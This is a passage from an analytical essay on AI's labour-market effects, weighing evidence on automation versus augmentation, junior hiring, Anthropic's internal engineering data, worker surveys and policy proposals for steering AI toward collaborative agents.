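The result most relevant to Unger and Narayanan compares automation with augmentation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took each occupation's automation and augmentation shares from the Anthropic Economic Index and tested both together with overall use. In occupations with an automation share one standard deviation higher, employment growth among the youngest workers was about ten percentage points lower. A higher augmentation share showed no clear link to growth among the youngest workers, but was associated with growth about 2.4 points faster among workers aged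 41 to 49. Newer Index data gave similar results.

This is the best evidence so far that the two kinds of use are associated with different outcomes for workers. It doesn't show that a more collaborative tool would have saved the missing jobs, because researchers didn't randomly assign tools to occupations. People delegate tasks that are easy to specify, and firms may need fewer beginners for such tasks however the software is designed. The automation measure also has all the problems of the Index it comes from.

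Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from a textbook and complements knowledge that comes with experience. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, though this pattern disappears after adjusting for the share of graduates. Employment of older workers grew faster in occupations that rely on experience, and this pattern remains after the adjustment. If the explanation is right, the trade in process traces could erode older workers' advantage.

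### Other explanations for the gap

Lambert and Schindler present the most direct challenge in *The Broken Ladder* (2026). They found that the link between AI exposure and the decline in junior employment weakened considerably once they accounted for working from home. Many exposed jobs can also be done remotely, and firms may hesitate to hire beginners whom they would have to train at a distance. That would hurt the same young people even if AI had no effect.

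Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation on the payroll records and found that adjusting for remote work reduced the gap between the most and least exposed occupations only from about 18 percentage points to 15. The gap also appeared in jobs that people rarely do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a decline in the junior share of new hires.

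The disagreement therefore probably comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and identified juniors by the seniority of their role, whereas the payroll study identified them by age. A 35-year-old who retrains as a programmer is junior by role but not by age. Profile data omit people without profiles, while the payroll sample has too many large firms and leaves out companies founded after it began. If young programmers had moved to start-ups, the payroll study would wrongly show a loss of jobs.

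Adjusting for education weakens the result more than adjusting for remote work does. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the gap from 18 points to about nine, and in the sample that starts in 2021 the adjusted gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may act through formal education, which teaches the kind of knowledge that models have. In that case the adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure. But if the pandemic damaged the education of recent graduates, the adjustment is right and the unadjusted gap overstates the effect of AI.

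Exposed occupations also began to lose ground more than two years before ChatGPT. They had gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020, and by late 2022 they were back where they had been before the pandemic. They then lost another 17 points, so a return to normal can't explain the whole decline.

The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a national survey run by the US Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about two percentage points in the survey, compared with 13 in the payroll sample. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows strong growth in exposed jobs for young people. The gap therefore looks real in white-collar business, but the size of the effect across the whole economy is much less certain.

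Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. The paper's comparison of automation and augmentation depends most on how Anthropic labels conversations, which matters because Brynjolfsson has argued for years that automation harms workers more than augmentation does.

The same change may not show up in a study of unemployment, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a café counts as employed. Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, according to TechInformed, though they saw tentative signs of slower hiring of workers aged 22 to 25.

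Employers describe a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, which reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, and only two described eliminating a job that someone held. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided it could manage without junior analysts because executives could now query the database themselves.

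Neely objects that writing and defending such queries is how a junior learns to question the results. The tool augmented the executives in this example by giving them an ability they had lacked, but it also automated the work of an analyst the company never hired. The companies were Anthropic's own customers, as Neely also notes, so they would not include firms that had tried Claude and dropped it.

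### Programming, where agents write most of the code

Programming has the most process traces and some of the most capable agents, so Unger and Narayanan's hopes for collaboration should be easiest to test there. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, a figure Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The company's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

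By the October essay's definitions, Anthropic has automated the task of writing code but not the whole job of a programmer. If building software is about a third of that job, as Narayanan estimated, an agent that writes 90% of the code takes over about 30% of the job. The engineers who remain can produce far more than before, so AI has augmented their job. The 90% figure alone doesn't show whether programmers are better off.

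In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found from the company's own records that, by August, the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that engineers' commits (saved changes to a code archive) had increased fivefold in six months.

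More commits do not necessarily mean better software. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, describes a comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. The adopters added much more code, and agent-written code was no more likely than human-written code to be deleted or reverted. This is mildly reassuring about quality, but adoption was not randomly assigned, and teams overwhelmed by new code may have less time to find problems in it.

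Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, so human attention is now the scarce resource at Anthropic. The concern in the October agenda is the opposite delay, in which a person waits for an agent. If an agent works for only a fifth of a session, doubling its speed would shorten the session by a tenth. A faster agent might save more time than that, because people may leave a session and start another when the agent is slow, and then take a long time to come back.

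The same scarcity limits what a white-box agent can achieve by showing its work. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. An engineer with six agents can't follow all their assumptions, so either the agents must pick out the few assumptions that matter or the engineer must run fewer agents. The company's culture encourages running more agents, and one employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything.

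Employees have responded by doing what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, building tools to monitor agents and managing what they do. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) sees this as an example of an old lesson from safety research, that automation changes people's work rather than reducing it. Hochstein also notes that the study does not examine whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

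It is harder to tell whether the new work uses an engineer's expertise. In a study of Claude Code sessions over seven months, Anthropic found that people with more knowledge of the subject succeeded more often, but experts had only a modest lead over intermediate users. Sessions also shifted toward work the agent carried out from end to end. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they reported taking on tasks beyond their normal skills and projects they had previously neglected. Some worried about losing deep technical competence or the ability to supervise the AI. Their worry fits the experiments in which people did worse after losing an assistant, but a survey can't show whether they have lost these skills.

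Junior programmers have the clearest reason for concern. Since early 2025, their share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, and their share of its technical staff has fallen from 21% to 14%. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, about a third of the company's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said in April that they had hired fewer people because of AI.

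The company tripled in size within a year, so the number of juniors may not have fallen even though their share did. If technical staff grew by half, a fall from 21% to 14% would leave the number of juniors unchanged, and faster growth would increase it. A growing company can take on more senior people without dismissing anyone, which most employers can't do. At a company of constant size, the same hiring policy would reduce the number of juniors as they were promoted or left.

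Autor and Thompson expected coding tools to help senior engineers more than junior ones, and these figures are consistent with that. Other causes could contribute, since a famous company can attract experienced people it couldn't hire before. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of outside researchers who questioned the motives behind the report and its framing shortly before an expected stock market listing. A company that sells agents benefits when investors believe agents can do the work of staff.

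Employment of young software developers has fallen across the wider sample of firms in the payroll study. But leaving out computing occupations hardly changed the study's estimate for workers aged 22 to 25, so the pattern among young workers is not limited to programming.

Programming therefore supports part of the October agenda. A profession with readable code and good records got tools that let experienced programmers do more while staying in charge. But those advantages didn't stop the tools from becoming more autonomous, and they seem to have done little for people trying to enter the profession.

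### What workers want from AI

None of these records show what workers would choose. WORKBank, a database that Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) built at Stanford for *Future of Work with AI Agents*, is probably the largest attempt to ask them task by task. The researchers asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from the workers' own jobs. Even after thinking about the risk to their jobs, workers favoured automation for 46% of the tasks. Their most common reason was that it would free time for more valuable work.

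The survey also asked how much human involvement people wanted, on a scale from an agent that does everything to one that can't work without a person. An equal partnership was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers don't reject automation, but many would like the middle arrangement that Unger and Narayanan think researchers neglect. The answers date from early 2025, when few people had used an agent for a whole day's work.

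The Economic Index's June report includes a newer survey, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 and linked to about 9,700 respondents' use of Claude. Anthropic asked them what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half hoped for meaningful work alongside AI, careers that still mattered or new kinds of jobs. Just over half hoped that AI would automate the tedious parts of their work. Many evidently want both, which is consistent if they have different tasks in mind. About a third hoped for widely shared economic gains.

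People who used Claude in the most automated way were also the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work. This counts against the idea that delegation makes people feel replaceable, although people who delegate to an agent have chosen to and keep the benefit. Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job in the next year, while more than a third put the chance above 60% for a junior colleague, whose work they may be delegating to an agent.

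Most respondents also felt that they learned more with AI (68%) and that it made their skills more valuable (57%). Heavy delegators reported learning as often as everyone else. Anthropic cautions that these are self-assessments and that skills can erode unnoticed.

The sample is far from typical of the workforce. Everyone in it used Claude regularly. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees, and only 12% were women. Women delegated less than men and worked with Claude more iteratively, even in similar occupations, so a survey with as many women as men might have found more collaboration.

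### Agents that nobody has built

Records of AI use depend on which products people can get. When people wrote a blog post or article with Claude, the median conversation took 13 rounds in the chat window or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output. Most of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of task, and it remained among sessions that used the same type of model.

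Some of those users surely chose Claude Code because they wanted to delegate, but the comparison still suggests that product design affects how much people collaborate, and Unger and Narayanan's argument depends on this. The current balance between automation and augmentation is therefore a poor measure of what people would do with better collaborative tools. For example, usage records can't show lawyers correcting an agent's assumptions if no agent on the market lists those assumptions.

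Usage logs also don't measure how valuable each use is. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of scientists' Claude sessions, although surveyed scientists rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. Scientists may use AI for analysis because today's models are good at it. A developer who relied on usage logs to decide what to build next would keep improving data analysis.

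Surveys have a similar limit. A worker who says they want an equal partnership with an agent has to imagine that partnership, and might change their mind after a week of answering a real agent's questions. The payroll study ranks jobs by how much a language model could affect their existing tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that such measures only partly capture new products and new kinds of work, where they expect AI to help people most.

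An employer could learn more by randomly assigning teams a black-box or white-box agent built on the same model, then tracking work quality, hours and hiring for a year. Anthropic could start with a simpler trial, because it already runs a chat product and a more autonomous one on the same models and could randomize which one it offers new users first.

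## Ways to steer AI development

Even if a trial like that showed teams did better work with a white-box agent, someone would still have to persuade companies to build one. The last section of Unger and Narayanan's essay outlines "a bottom-up, market-driven approach" to steering AI's development and deployment. Acemoglu and other economists doubt the market will change direction on its own and want governments to change taxes, grants and laws.

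### A plan that starts with buyers

A market will favour collaborative agents only if some buyers gain from them. In the bakery example, clause 14 left the bakery to bear £25,000 of the loss if one fault spoiled three loads and counted as one incident. Suppose the white-box review takes the lawyer two hours longer than the black-box review, at £100 an hour. The extra £200 is worth spending if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 0.8 percentage points. But if the bakery paid an outside law firm a fixed fee, the firm would pay for the two hours and the bakery would bear the loss, so the firm would have a reason to buy the black box. Demand for collaborative agents should therefore be strongest among buyers who bear the losses from their own mistakes.

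Developers also have to profit from such tools, and some companies have built them without any special policy. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI assistant from Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, that drafts maintenance reports for engineers to correct. It has reportedly halved the time engineers spend on these reports. In 2024, software developers at a Chinese delivery platform noticed that couriers with impaired hearing struggled to make the phone calls they often needed to get into customers' buildings. The developers added a chatbot that turned the courier's text into speech and the customer's speech into text. These couriers had received more bad reviews than others with similar experience. The chatbot closed that gap, and they then outperformed their colleagues.

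The delivery app is a good example of steering from the bottom up. The fix was cheap and benefited both the platform and the couriers. The Schneider figure is harder to interpret because it measures only speed, and faster work can reduce the number of engineers an employer needs. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the tool to raise demand for engineers and electricians but have no data on wages.

Demand and good technology may not be enough, because users and engineers may not control what a product's owners do. Acemoglu gives an example in a July 2026 essay, published in Chinese translation by Huxiu as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). He began using the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking in 1997, when an injury stopped him typing, and it was already nearly 95% accurate. A Belgian company bought Dragon's maker in 2000 and went bankrupt within months. A later owner gradually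 shifted its focus from consumers to hospitals and businesses. By Acemoglu's account, speech recognition on PCs today is only slightly better than in 2000, although the underlying technology kept improving.

Buyers also need a way to recognise a collaborative agent. In *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity*, Klinova pointed out in 2021 that a growing number of companies claimed their AI "augments humans". A seller can make this claim whether or not it is true, and even makers of surveillance software often say it helps workers be productive. Klinova wants sellers to disclose how their systems affect the demand for labour and to publish independent surveys of the workers who use them. The surveys would cover whether those workers had a say in introducing the system and how they can contest its decisions.

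An employer deciding what to buy would need performance figures as well. The most useful figures would compare people with the agent, people without it and the agent alone, and include the hours each took. A seller could also plant errors in the agent's work and report how many users caught them. Few researchers collect even the basic comparison. Until buyers can get such figures, a company that builds a good white-box agent will struggle to charge more for it than a rival that only advertises its agent as "collaborative".

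### Are businesses turning back?

Unger and Narayanan write that a small but growing number of businesses are starting to favor collaboration after automation disappointed them economically. Some cases of disappointment are well documented, but they are weaker evidence that these businesses then chose collaborative AI.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot was reducing the number of calls. The staff's union replied that calls were increasing. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed, and let the employees keep their jobs.

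In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the assistant's first month, the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant. By November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved the company $60 million.

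Some automation permanently replaces human work. *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American research organisation, describes how AT&T replaced telephone operators with mechanical switches. Operating a switchboard had been one of the most common jobs for American women. Many operators lost their jobs, and years later they were less likely to be working or had moved to lower-paying occupations. Younger women who would once have become operators found other work, without a significant fall in wages. The mechanical switches led to the digital ones that telephone networks use now.

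Connecting a call is easy to specify, and the caller knows at once whether it has worked. A customer with a disputed payment may need someone to find out what went wrong, which probably explains why Klarna kept people for part of the work. Klarna and the bank retreated from full automation by keeping or hiring people, and Klarna divided its customers between people and AI. But neither company replaced its bot with an agent that shared its intermediate work with employees, so this is not yet the collaboration that Unger and Narayanan have in mind.

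Three companies also can't show whether the number is growing. Journalists are more likely to report an embarrassing reversal than software that keeps working, so a count of news stories would exaggerate the trend. A better test would follow the same few hundred companies for several years and record which extended automation and which cut it back. The two recent cases involve chatbots from 2024 and 2025, and a company disappointed by those might be satisfied with a current agent.

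Acemoglu makes the broader claim that several studies have found no significant productivity gain at most companies that adopted AI. This is weak support for collaboration in particular, because companies may need time to reorganise, as factories did with electricity, and collaborative tools would face the same delay.

### What computer scientists learn to value

Unger and Narayanan blame the culture and curricula of computer science for part of the tilt toward automation. Klinova makes a similar criticism, quoting the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who wrote that the field's goal "has always been to create human-level or superhuman AI". Researchers with this goal naturally measure progress by comparing a machine with a person on the same task, which doesn't show how much a tool could help the person do it better.

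Klinova adds that leading figures in technology tend to favour redistribution but strongly oppose regulation of technology. Someone with both views can automate jobs in good conscience, expecting the government to compensate the people who lose them. Brynjolfsson's warning that the winners from free trade failed to pay the promised compensation applies to this attitude.

Employers also influence what students want to learn. Acemoglu and colleagues report that industry hired nearly 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Even if a department taught collaborative design, most of its doctoral students would still go on to work for companies with their own priorities.

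Teachers are already changing the curriculum because of AI, though mostly for a different reason. AI now does much of the writing, testing and debugging of programs that computer science degrees have concentrated on. The white paper *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (Cristea, 2026) reports on two workshops in Singapore that brought together teachers, students and people from industry. It recommends more emphasis on designing systems and on understanding and verifying what AI produces.

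Fisler, Krishnamurthi and Littman (2026), in *Teaching Novice Computing and Programming in the Agentic AI Era*, propose a similar change for beginners. They compare a coding agent to a "flaky compiler" because it turns ordinary language into a running program, but not reliably. They therefore argue that introductory courses should teach software engineering methods that students now meet in later years, so that beginners learn to specify a program properly and take responsibility for what they make with AI.

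These reforms would produce better users of agents. White-box agents need such users, since an engineer who can't judge an assumption gains little from seeing it. But designing an agent for lawyers or nurses takes other skills, such as observing people at work and running experiments with them. A teacher could encourage these skills by grading a student's agent twice, once on what it does alone and once on what a law student achieves with it. The second grade would give credit for features that help the user but don't improve what the agent does alone.

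Stanford's business school describes a course that Jennifer Aaker and Fei-Fei Li taught for three years on building AI that "augments human dignity and autonomy". INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* proposes teaching entrepreneurs and developers how their design choices affect jobs, just as many now learn about algorithmic bias. Tadepalli's objection limits what such a course could teach, because a designer can't know how much customers will buy at a lower price. Students could still learn to ask whether a tool leaves its user with work that requires a scarce skill.

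Other computer scientists would move the discipline toward autonomy. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that computer scientists have organised their field around the process, which executes a program, and should now also organise it around the agent, which pursues a goal. A degree built on this idea would put autonomous agents near its centre. But Foster also lists "opaque continuous operation" as a recurring failure of today's agents and says that oversight and interfaces need new research. Someone could therefore accept Foster's whole proposal and still work on white-box agents.

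None of this measures how far universities favour automation. A researcher could test whether they do by counting how many computer science degrees require a course on human-computer interaction, and by comparing how often departments hire and promote people who study human-AI teams versus people who build autonomous systems.

### What governments could change

Acemoglu's July essay appeared in the first issue of *The Humanist Review of AI*. magCulture's shop listing for the issue names Microsoft AI as the magazine's funder. Microsoft sells AI agents, though some of Acemoglu's proposals would cost large technology companies money.

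The essay recommends four policies, and Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson had listed nine in February. Only equal taxation is on both lists, though some of the other proposals have similar aims:

| Proposal | Source | What it would change | Who would judge what is good for workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal taxes on labour and capital | Both | The cost of hiring people relative to buying machines and software | Nobody; each firm would choose for itself |
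| Demonstration projects | Essay | Which tools developers can afford to try | Officials who award the subsidies |
| Research grants and prizes | Paper | Which problems researchers work on | Officials and expert reviewers |
| Digital advertising tax | Essay | The profits of companies that live on advertising | Nobody |
| Antitrust enforcement | Paper | Start-ups' chances against dominant firms | Nobody; regulators would judge competition |
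| Data markets | Essay | Experts' ability to sell records of their work | Each expert who sells or refuses |
| Legal protection of expertise | Paper | Employers' freedom to train AI on their staff | Lawmakers, then individual workers |
| Investment in health care and education | Paper | What hospitals and schools buy | Public bodies, with professionals, patients and parents |
| AI expertise in government | Paper | Officials' ability to assess AI | Civil servants |
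| A voice for workers | Paper | Rules on surveillance and untested AI | Workers and unions, through lawmakers |
| Looser occupational licensing | Paper | Who may do a task | Lawmakers and licensing boards |

An example with invented numbers shows how the tax proposal could change a firm's decision to automate. Suppose a worker can do a task for $100 before tax and software can do it for $110. If labour is taxed at 25% and software at 5%, the firm pays $125 for the worker and $115.50 for the software, so it automates even though the software costs more before tax. If both are taxed at 15%, the worker costs $115 and the software $126.50, so the firm keeps the worker.

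Taxing labor and capital equally would remove one reason for wasteful automation without requiring anyone to define pro-worker AI. But collaborative software is capital too, so a higher tax on software would also make a white-box agent more expensive for the bakery's lawyer. The policy would help people compete with machines without helping collaborative agents compete with autonomous ones.

An advertising tax would work even less directly. Acemoglu hopes it would weaken the dominance of large technology companies, which keeps out firms with other ideas. However, a company that earned its money by selling autonomous agents to businesses would pay little of the tax.

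Governments have more direct influence over what they buy. Public insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest, for example, that these programmes use their payment rules to support nurse practitioners who treat patients with the help of AI. As a precedent, they cite a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic health records. The share of hospitals with these records rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. This shows that governments can get hospitals to adopt a technology quickly, though they could spread a bad tool just as fast.

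Acemoglu and colleagues want grants for research on designing AI that supports people's decisions and learning. The US government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. Private and university funding for this kind of design research can be small by comparison. *AI's Future Is Still a Choice*, a page from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), links to an announcement of $3.5 million for seven teams, or $500,000 each. Grants are also the policy closest to the October agenda, because a reviewer can ask whether people working with an AI outperformed the AI alone without forecasting employment.

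Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest having several developers compete for prizes modelled on those of the US defence research agency. Most of the developers would fail, and the researchers doubt that American politicians would tolerate so many publicly funded failures.

Acemoglu wants data markets in which experts can create good data and sell it, which could include process traces. The February paper argues that few employees would willingly train an apprentice meant to replace them. Payment alone would give experts little control, though. Suppose a developer needs records from 1,000 lawyers. A lawyer who refuses protects nobody, because the developer can ask another, so each does better to accept a modest fee. Lawyers as a group might then lose more in future earnings than they were paid. A union or professional body that bargained for all of them could demand a higher price or restrict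 how the developer used the records.

Acemoglu's timetable matters for all of these policies. In 2024 he estimated that AI could automate about 20% of the work in the American economy, and that firms would automate about a quarter of that, or 5% of all work, within ten years. In the July essay he concedes that models have since improved faster than he expected. The 20% estimate now looks low, given the length of the tasks that agents can finish. His estimate of how quickly firms would adopt AI may hold up better. If both estimates were too low, governments would have less time to influence AI's direction than he assumes.

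### Who would do the steering

The economist Joshua Gans argues in *WTF is pro worker AI* that the February proposals start from a confused idea. He points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people an ability can make that ability worth less. Universal schooling did this to reading and writing, yet nobody calls schooling anti-worker. Gans also calls the nine policies a "laundry list" with no clear connection to a market failure. Doctors, for instance, would be unlikely to see looser licensing as good for workers like themselves.

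The criticism is fair for some items on the list, such as government expertise in AI, which may be useful but doesn't correct a specific bias. Equal taxation corrects the bias from unequal taxes, which are a clear reason for firms to automate too much. Antitrust enforcement addresses the power of dominant firms to set the direction for start-ups.

EIG objects that governments can't know enough to steer AI development. To identify a technology that destroys jobs for little gain, an official would have to predict how people will use it, how much more firms will produce, and what later inventions it will make possible. The laser's inventor was still looking for uses for it four years after building it. EIG also fears that the largest AI companies, which understand the technology better than any regulator, would write the rules in their own favour. It prefers policies that help workers who lose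 their jobs, since these would be useful whatever AI turns out to do.

This is a strong argument against letting officials approve or forbid individual tools. It is weaker against equal taxes, which require no such predictions. EIG accepts that public grants helped create the internet and GPS, but adds that grant reviewers don't ask how a technology will affect jobs. Reviewers who funded white-box agents wouldn't have to ask either, since they could judge how well people work with the agents.

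The same dispute surrounds a joint statement of July 2026. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Prominent economists and tech leaders say AI's impact must be studied* that more than 200 researchers and executives warned of large-scale job losses but also said AI could bring large gains in living standards. Acemoglu signed the statement, but the economics writer Noah Smith did not. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, Smith recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, but their hiring and salaries then boomed. Smith doubts that inventors who can't foresee such effects can design AI to produce the effects they want. He also complains that Acemoglu never explains who would do the steering.

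Acemoglu has since given at least a general answer in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). He argues that democratic institutions should decide AI's direction if it will change everyone's life as much as its makers predict. He rejects the view that citizens should leave the matter to experts because politics is too polarised or AI too complicated. Gans agrees that AI laboratories impose their own choices on everyone else, but worries about controls imposed before anyone has tried a technology. He thinks Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI to safe uses would leave experimentation to a few.

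A market-driven plan fits Gans's preference for experiment, since many companies can try different agents and drop the ones that fail. But employers usually buy the agents that workers use, and an employer may be happy with a tool that its staff dislike. Acemoglu and colleagues mention the call centre company Teleperformance, which used AI to analyse video from cameras in employees' homes and sent managers screenshots of people eating at their desks. Customers' choices alone are unlikely to correct that, so Klinova's worker surveys or a union's veto would give workers a say that the market doesn't give them.

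### If collaboration makes replacement easier

Competition might push developers toward replacing workers even with good information and fair taxes. Suppose a lawyer costs a firm £80,000 a year. An agent that replaced the lawyer could be worth up to £80,000 a year to the firm, while a tool that let the lawyer do 25% more work could be worth about £20,000, so the agent's developer could charge far more. If the agent's mistakes cost the firm more than £60,000 a year, the tool would be worth more, but its advantage would shrink as the agent improved.

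Pricing also affects developers' incentives. A developer that charges per user loses revenue when a customer employs fewer people, so it has a reason to keep people in the work, whereas one that charges per finished task does not.

Collaborative tools may also make later automation easier. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) treats augmentation as the first stage of AI adoption at work, which spreads quickly because a company can add it without reorganising anything. A teacher might first use AI to help draft a lesson plan. In the second stage, the AI plans the lessons, writes the tests and helps grade them. Klinova warned that workers who use an assistive tool may not know they are training their own substitute. A white-box agent would record unusually good data for training a substitute, because every correction shows what the agent lacked.

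Contracts could limit the danger by forbidding developers to train autonomous agents on a customer's corrections. But the customer would have to want this, and an employer might prefer the savings from automation. Workers would be safer where their contribution changes from case to case. For example, an agent could learn from records of last year's lorry loads to ask what a cargo is worth, but it couldn't learn the value of next month's cargo from them. Even then, the agent could learn to ask the dispatch manager directly.

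Another objection is that the choice between automation and augmentation is out of date. In MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation*, published in October 2026, Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan argue that the choice made sense when AI helped employees with single tasks, but that agents can now carry out whole workflows while people supervise them. They advise managers to redesign a few valuable workflows around agents, and to use the productivity gains for new products, services, markets and jobs as well as for cutting costs. They list the risk of substitution as one factor to consider when choosing a workflow.

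This fits the economics, because new services create new tasks, which help workers more reliably than doing old tasks faster. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that people remember the Ford Motor Company for new products, not for cutting costs by a few percentage points. But a business that is new to one company may only take customers from another, whose employees then lose work. A manager under pressure to raise this year's profit may also prefer a guaranteed saving to an uncertain new market.

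People who redesign a workflow still have to choose what kind of agent to put in it. Kellogg and Ramakrishnan expect people to supervise and govern agents, and a supervisor who sees only the finished contract can't tell that the agent mistook cream cakes for dry goods.
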